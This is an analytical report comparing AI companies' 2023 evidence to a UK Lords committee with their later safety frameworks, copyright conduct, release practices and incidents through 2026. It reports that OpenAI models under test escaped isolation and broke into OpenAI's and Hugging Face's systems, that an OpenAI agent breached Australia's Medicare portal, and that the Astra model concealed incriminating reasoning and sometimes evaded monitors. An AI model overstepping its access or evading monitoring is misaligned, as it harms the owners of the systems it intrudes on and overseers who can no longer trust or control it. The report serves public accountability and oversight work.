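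Meta wanted more books because they are long, consistent and usually well written. It first tried to license them, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But individual authors, rather than publishers, often held the rights to license books for AI training, and only one publisher quoted a price. In October 2022 Meta had downloaded LibGen, a "shadow library" that offers books and articles for free whether or not they are under copyright, to see whether its contents were useful. In spring 2023, after staff had taken the matter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, the company decided to train on that material and then abandoned the licensing talks. Early in 2024 it also downloaded Anna's Archive, a larger compilation of shadow libraries. In all, it downloaded at least 666 copies of the thirteen authors' books.

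Meta had therefore made the decision about LibGen several months before Sherman told the peers that the company used "public data". His words were accurate if they meant data that anyone could download, but peers could easily have understood them to exclude pirated books. Sherman may not have known about the decision. The opt-outs he recommended would not have helped the thirteen authors, because Meta took its copies from collections they did not control.

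The committee also missed evidence that would have supported part of Meta's case. Witnesses disagreed about whether licensing could work at the scale language models require. Meta had recently tried licensing with a large budget and found that publishers often lacked the necessary rights. This was better evidence than Sherman's general caution about individual agreements. It would also have shown the peers that Meta had been willing to pay.

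Chhabria ruled on 25 June 2025 that training on these authors' books was fair use. He found that Meta's purpose was highly "transformative", since people read a novel for entertainment or education but use a language model for tasks such as translation and writing code. Even with prompts designed to extract the training text, neither side's expert got Llama to produce more than about 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the books. The authors' most promising argument was that AI could flood the market with competing books, but they offered no meaningful evidence that this would harm their sales.

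The victory was narrow, since it bound only the thirteen authors, and Chhabria wrote that they had "made the wrong arguments". He thought that training on copyrighted work without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. He also rejected the claim that rulings against developers would stop the technology. If copyrighted works were as necessary as the companies said, he wrote, "they will figure out a way to compensate copyright holders for it". This is also a reply to OpenAI's statement that training today's leading models without copyrighted material would be impossible. The authors later asked him for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

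The ruling left open whether Meta had illegally distributed books as well as copying them. Meta had used BitTorrent, whose users usually upload pieces of a file to others while downloading it. Van der Sar reported in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* that Meta argues any uploading was part of a fair use. He added that OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted in similar lawsuits to using books from shadow libraries. OpenAI had told the Lords only that it used information "publicly available on the internet", a phrase with the same ambiguity as Sherman's.

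Even courts have struggled to get full answers. In a related case, Meta said it had trained on only nine issues of a magazine published over 17 years, which a judge called "rather fanciful" (Law360, *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*). On 19 October 2026, another judge ordered Meta to name everyone who had approved the shadow-library downloads at issue (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen*, 2026), the people who could have answered Foster almost three years earlier.

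### The UK position in late 2026

Britain still had no exception for commercial mining and no new law on AI training. In late 2024 the Labour government had proposed letting developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out, but creative businesses overwhelmingly rejected the plan, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). In March 2026 the Lords committee urged ministers to rule out the plan and adopt a "licensing-first" approach with detailed disclosure of training data, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026). Later that month the government said that opting out was no longer its preferred option, but did not choose a replacement. In August, replying to Phelan's *Protect creators' rights*, a petition for compulsory disclosure, it said it would not change copyright law unless it was confident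 the changes would work. The courts had not settled the issue either. Getty Images lost its copyright claim against Stability AI in the High Court in 2025, having dropped its complaint about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. Getty went to the Court of Appeal, but Pinsent Masons warned in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* that the appeal would leave some issues open. In a letter of 13 October, published by the House of Commons as *AI and copyright* (2026), Dame Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons culture committee, asked a minister who in government was now responsible for AI and copyright.

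## How the companies' statements compare with their later conduct

Nobody in Britain could make the companies explain their safety work, as judges could make Meta explain where it got its training data. The best check on what the companies told the Lords in 2023 is therefore what they published and did over the next three years. Only some of their statements were promises. OpenAI promised to write a safety framework, and anyone can see whether it did. Google DeepMind described its existing red teaming, and later evidence can fit or contradict that description. Microsoft said frontier developers should need a licence, an opinion it could change without breaking a promise.

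| Company | What it told the committee in 2023 | Type of statement | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It would write a Preparedness Framework | Promise | Kept |
| OpenAI | A new Preparedness team would write it | Promise | Kept, though reports conflict on what later happened to the team |
| OpenAI | It rigorously tests any new system before release | Description | Not checkable |
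| OpenAI | Independent assessments should inform its decisions before release | Opinion | Partly kept |
| Google DeepMind | It uses internal and external red teaming | Description | Kept |
| Google DeepMind | Assessment by AISI is valuable | Opinion | Partly kept |
| Meta | It is "not dogmatic" about open models | Description | Kept |
| Microsoft | Developers of frontier models should need a licence | Opinion | Probably changed |

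### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI kept its most specific promise within two weeks. It had said in its document for the Bletchley summit that the framework would set out a range of actions to protect against catastrophe, and the December 2023 version did so. The company would score each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. It would release a model only if the score was medium or lower with safeguards in place, and it would stop developing a model that stayed at critical. OpenAI's evidence to the peers had included no such thresholds.

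In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the four scores with two thresholds, High and Critical. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could make a biological weapon with laboratory equipment and no human help. OpenAI will not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified them.

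OpenAI's framework also specifies who can stop a release, which the company had not told the Lords. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them, but outsiders have no vote.

OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is higher than the Lords committee's threshold for catastrophe. By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars, whereas the committee's scale put a catastrophe at tens of billions of pounds. A cyberattack that cost Britain £20 billion and killed nobody would be catastrophic by the committee's measure of cost but fall below OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI says its other safety work covers lesser harms.

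The revised framework no longer tracks persuasion. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company had stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would handle the problem in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning. But in May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, and which covers "harmful manipulation". OpenAI therefore had to address for regulators a danger similar to one it had removed from its own list. This supports the Lords' argument for legal requirements, since a company can drop a category from a voluntary policy whenever it likes.

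OpenAI can also lower its own requirements. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it might adjust them if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any change and to check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would make that judgement itself, when it might be losing customers to the rival.

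### How OpenAI handled its first Critical model

When OpenAI published its 2025 Preparedness Framework, it had not worked out which safeguards a Critical model would need. At the time, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out this gap, which became important sixteen months later.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, such as isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

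The Lords had asked OpenAI in 2023 whether credible warning indicators existed for the next generation of models. The framework provided one here, because tests gave a warning while the model was still inside the company. But another of OpenAI's unreleased models had recently caused harm without any such warning. During cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got round the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's own research systems and, without being told to, those of Hugging Face, which had also given evidence to the Lords. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their full abilities.

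OpenAI told the Lords in 2023 that it was investing in systems to detect misuse, but it did not have monitoring switched on for the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's evidence concerned misuse, and nobody had misused the model in this case, so the evidence was not false. But the peers had asked about catastrophic risk in general, and OpenAI's answer gave them little reason to think about what a model might do during its own safety tests.

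After the two events, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new monitoring system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, then pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring, which no law required, adds roughly 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it covers.

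OpenAI's framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but the rule was too vague to settle whether the company complied. OpenAI did not halt everything, and by 18 August it was running some Astra training and testing under the new controls while much of the rest remained paused. It could reasonably argue that those controls were the safeguards it had to specify. A critic could reply that the company wrote the standard and declared some of its work compliant within days, so outsiders had no earlier standard to judge it by.

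OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning, and confirmed that it was Critical for cybersecurity. Two days earlier it had said it would limit access to the most advanced cyber abilities, at first to a group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra was also harder to monitor. It had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

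These results only partly support OpenAI's forecast to the Lords that capability and safety would improve "in tandem". Astra behaved better than Sol in most of the tests. But its developers had more trouble detecting when it behaved badly, which matters because a safety record is less reliable if the model can hide some of its failures.

OpenAI is now rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the document dated from 2023 and that models were reaching thresholds its writers had only imagined. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* organised the company's safeguards by stage: containing models during research, testing and monitoring them before and during internal use, and protecting the public after release. The 2023 framework, like the Lords' proposal for mandatory tests, had concentrated on the decision to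 release, but the Hugging Face breach happened before any such decision.

It is less clear whether OpenAI kept the team it promised. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded it in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Even if the newspaper was right, OpenAI had kept its promise to the Lords, which was to create a team and have it write a framework, not to keep the team for any length of time.

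### Outside testing of OpenAI's models

OpenAI told the committee that independent experts should validate its approach to safety, and that their assessments should inform its decisions "at least in part" before release. It has often acted on this. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a report to the OECD, says that more than 100 outside red teamers tested GPT-4o, a model the company released in May 2024. The red teamers spoke 45 languages between them and tested versions from different stages of training over several months. OpenAI's evidence to the Lords had included no comparable detail about any model.

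The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut some safety testing from months to days, and that testers blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Both accounts may be right, because software can run thousands of standard questions overnight, but experts such as biologists still need time to devise new ones.

OpenAI told the Lords that it rigorously tests "any new system". In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without publishing a system card on its safety tests, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and did not need one. OpenAI may have tested the model thoroughly, but without a report nobody outside the company could tell.

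OpenAI promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra's abilities. The overview it published at release mentions external attempts to get round the model's refusals but does not name the testers, and it leaves further detail to a much longer system card. OpenAI (2026) continued to revise that card after the release, adding results from updated alignment tests on 22 September. Updating a safety report is sensible, but people who started using Astra on 3 September could not have taken the later results into account.

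OpenAI has become more definite about what governments should do. In 2023 it supported independent red teaming but did not say that anyone should be required to allow it. In its 2026 policy paper, it called for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release and said governments should enact safety and security requirements. This brought it closer to the Lords' position, although the paper was also a response to an incident that OpenAI's own models had caused.

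### Google DeepMind and the Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Zoubin Ghahramani described red teaming to the peers and listed risks, but did not say what test result would make Google stop. Google DeepMind partly filled this gap on 17 May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework, which introduced the critical capability levels that Google later described to the OECD. The first version covered autonomy, biological threats, cyberattacks and AI research. Google planned to repeat its tests whenever the computing power behind a model grew sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, so that a model would not pass a dangerous level between tests. In two revisions in 2025, it added material on models that deceive their operators or resist being shut down, and a capability level for harmful manipulation. It added the manipulation level a few months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion.

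Google signed the Seoul commitments four days after publishing the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Signatories agreed to be open about how they were carrying out their promises and to explain how outsiders, such as governments, took part in assessing risks. Google had also promised the White House in 2023 that it would report publicly on the capabilities and limits of significant new models.

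On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a safety report. Google published a model card (a short document on a model's abilities, limits and tests) 22 days later, with only a brief section on safety. A fuller report on 28 April mentioned outside testers but did not name them or say whether AISI was among them.

In an open letter in August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They asked the company to publish its safety evaluations when it releases a model and to name the outside organisations that test it. The signatories included Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, who campaigns for children's safety online. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, organised the letter.

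Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. It said its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous safety checks, some of them by AISI and other third parties. It told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that it had given AISI the model only after the 25 March release. In April a Google executive had said that the March version was experimental and that a model card would come with the full launch. But by then Google had offered the model to all users of the free Gemini app.

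Google's defence is strongest on the wording, because neither the Seoul text nor the White House text set a deadline, so a report published a month late still counts as published. But safety reports are partly meant to let customers and governments judge a model before they rely on it, and labelling a model "experimental" does not make it any safer for the people using it. The parliamentarians had a stronger case about AISI. Ghahramani had called third-party assessment by the institute "incredibly valuable" and had said that risks needed careful assessment before a product goes out, but the institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro too late to influence its release.

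Google was more open about its next major model, Gemini 3. At the launch in November 2025, it named several of the outside firms that had assessed the model, published a report comparing the results with its framework, and said it had given AISI early access. The letter may have contributed to this, though Google did not say so.

Google's position on regulation has hardly changed. Alexandria Walden, the company's global head of human rights, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 21 January 2026 that regulating AI was necessary but "must be done well", almost exactly what Ghahramani had told the Lords. She too preferred rules for each sector. When Baroness Kennedy described an accountant who had used AI and produced a wrong tax bill, Walden replied that the bodies overseeing the profession should issue guidance on how its members use AI. The transcript of the session, *Human rights and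 the regulation of AI* (2025), has the wrong year in its heading.

Baroness Lawrence asked Walden what would happen if an AI "decided to go rogue". Walden described executive oversight before launch and monitoring afterwards. As in 2023, the witness's answer was less informative than the company's written policy. Walden did not mention the critical capability levels that Google had published twenty months earlier, which would have given the committee something definite to examine.

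### AISI's access to models before release

AISI had struggled to get early access to models from the start, not only in the case of Gemini. Rishi Sunak had announced in 2023 that leading laboratories would share their models with Britain. In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not let the institute test their newest models before release, and that Google DeepMind had allowed only some access. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to jump through hoops in every country and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before release a nice idea that was very difficult to implement.

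Some of the difficulty was practical. Developers often keep changing a model until days before launch. An institute that tests an early version may therefore miss a fault in the final one, but waiting for the final version may leave it less than a week for testing. Companies also worry about leaks. These problems were already known in 2024, but the companies had still allowed ministers to announce their cooperation.

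AISI's access to models improved in the summer of 2024, when Anthropic gave it Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June. In the autumn the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of that model, then OpenAI's o1, and published their findings. By December 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models, though not all before release.

AISI does not need permission to test an open model after release, because it can download the weights like anyone else. Rob Sherman told the human rights committee in February 2026 that AISI and its foreign counterparts had used Meta's Llama to practise joint testing. That work was useful for developing methods, but it does not show that Meta let anyone in government examine a model before deciding to release it.

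In late 2026 AISI had early access to some of the most advanced models, so the companies had partly kept the promise Sunak announced. However, each company could end its arrangement, and AISI could not insist on seeing a particular model. British officials feared losing access if Parliament made testing compulsory. The Gemini case shows that even a cooperative company may hand over an important model late.

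### Meta's turn towards closed models

Sherman told the Lords in 2023 that Meta supported open source but was "not dogmatic" about it. Over the next eighteen months the company sounded more committed. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay calling open source "the path forward" for AI, and Meta released the weights of a Llama model that it considered as good as the best closed models. Meta published the first Llama 4 models in April 2025.

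In February 2025 Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, which indicated what kind of test result would stop a release. The framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. If a model would provide significant help towards one of the catastrophes Meta describes, the company classes it as high risk and will not release it until safeguards reduce the danger. If a model would enable a catastrophe that nobody could otherwise cause, Meta classes it as critical and will stop developing it. Meta decides how to class each model, but the framework still gives more detail than the peers heard about Llama 2.

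Zuckerberg became more cautious in July 2025, when he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first of its new Muse family of models, without publishing the weights, though it hoped to open future versions. In October it introduced the more capable Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full.

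Sherman gave evidence to Parliament again on 25 February 2026, six weeks before Muse Spark appeared, this time to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. According to the uncorrected transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he said that people worry about AI as a "black box" and offered open models as a "glass box". He said that even someone who distrusted Meta's disclosures could get hold of its models and see how they work. He did not tell the committee that Meta's next major model might be closed. His description fitted Llama but not Muse Spark, the model Meta was promoting most heavily by April.

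The change is consistent with his 2023 answer, as almost any release decision would have been, because a company that is "not dogmatic" can publish every model or none. The change could make Meta's products safer in one respect, because the company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers. However, outside researchers can no longer inspect the weights, so they depend more on what Meta publishes about its tests.

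Sherman was more specific about some aspects of safety than he had been with the Lords. He said Meta publishes details of its evaluations when it releases a model, and assesses risks from chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks under its framework. He also said AISI's technical tests could show whether a model was dangerous, so that developers could reduce the risks or "withdraw the model". He did not explain how developers could withdraw a model that people had already downloaded.

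He was more guarded about liability. In 2023 he had divided responsibility between the company that builds a model, the company that puts it into a product, and the user. When Baroness Chakrabarti asked in 2026 who should be responsible if a model gave bad legal advice or encouraged someone towards suicide, he said he "would not feel comfortable expressing a view" on the right legal framework. He thought a court would have to consider who had been best placed to prevent the harm. By 2026 families had sued AI companies over suicides, so the question was less hypothetical and a policy executive had more reason to be careful.

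Sherman's advice on false answers had also changed. When Lord Murray asked whether a language model would tell him the truth, Sherman said it was designed to but did not always do so. He suggested asking the model for its percentage confidence, because AIs were "pretty good at understanding" how confident they were. He gave no figures for how often Meta's models were right when they reported, say, 90 per cent confidence, and without them a user could mistake the percentage for a measured accuracy rate.

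### Microsoft's missing licence

Owen Larter told the Lords that frontier models and the data centres that train them should be licensed. Ginny Badanes, who runs Microsoft's Tech for Society programme, did not call for licensing of either when she appeared beside Sherman in 2026. She called the UK's approach "a sensible start", although it included no licences. When Sir Desmond Swayne asked what the committee should recommend, she proposed "interoperable risk-based obligations" for high-impact and high-capability systems, and better labelling of AI-generated content.

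A licence could be one such obligation, and nobody asked her whether Microsoft still wanted one. But she was invited to name her two most important recommendations, and she would probably have mentioned licences if Microsoft still considered them essential. The political climate had also changed. In 2023 the US government was asking developers for more safety information, but by 2026 the Trump administration had spent a year opposing new restrictions on AI.

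Badanes also made a comparison that supports Larter's earlier position on licensing. Asked how the world could protect itself from the most serious threats, she pointed to aviation, where a plane can take off in one country, fly over five others and land in another under shared safety standards. Aviation works this way partly because regulators must certify a new type of aircraft before it can carry passengers, so treating frontier models the same way would mean licensing them.

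Microsoft published its own policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, in February 2025. OpenAI later gave a separate document the same name. Microsoft tracks whether a model could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or could act autonomously in dangerous ways. It says it will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. Larter had wanted a regulator to check that developers had dealt with the risks they found. Under the framework, Microsoft does this check itself, with advice from outside experts.

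The peers never learned in 2023 whether Microsoft tested OpenAI's models itself, but the hearing answered that question. Peter Swallow, a Labour MP, asked how Microsoft could control bias in its Copilot assistant when other companies' models powered it. Badanes said that Microsoft had more control over its own, smaller models, but put the others through similar processes when it built them into its products. It could not do this during training. Microsoft therefore does carry out its own checks, but only after the models' developers have made many of the important decisions.

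Both witnesses thought extinction from AI unlikely. Sherman, who had earlier told the Lords that superintelligence was far off, called the most extreme risks "remote" and said companies also had to spend time on present harms. Meta had set up a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs since his evidence to the Lords. Sherman told the committee that progress would be gradual, leaving time to evaluate each model and build safeguards. The breach of Hugging Face that summer showed that a model can surprise its developer even when progress is gradual.

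### Anthropic's pause and Australia's Medicare portal

Anthropic gave no evidence to the Lords, but in 2023 it made the strictest promise of any large developer. Its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities, whatever its competitors did. It removed that unilateral commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It said the science of testing had not produced the clear answers Anthropic had hoped for, so it was often hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also thought one company could not achieve some of the strongest protections without help from governments, which had been slow to act. It replaced the old rule with a promise to report regularly and publicly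 on its models' risks and to publish a list of safety goals, and it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

The argument about competitors has some merit, and OpenAI had reserved a similar right to adjust its requirements. But the argument applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and a unilateral commitment is valuable because it holds when rivals do not follow. The Lords committee had warned that voluntary commitments could lapse when a company's leaders changed. Dario Amodei was Anthropic's chief executive throughout, so the case suggests that competition can be enough to make a commitment lapse.

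Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, as Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026. OpenAI had paused some of its training in August. Each company decided for itself when to stop and when to start again.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

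OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 to share information about managing risks with governments, and had cited those commitments in its evidence to the Lords. The promise set no deadline for reporting an incident and did not specify which governments. OpenAI may have needed some of the three months to discover what its agent had done, so the gap between the breach and the notification does not show how long the company knew about the breach before reporting it. Either way, the Australian officials responsible for the portal could not check for damage or fix the weakness until they knew about it.

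OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which generally gives large developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Californian authorities. An intrusion with minor effects might not meet the Act's definition of such an incident. Australia would have needed its own reporting rule to be sure of hearing about an intrusion sooner.
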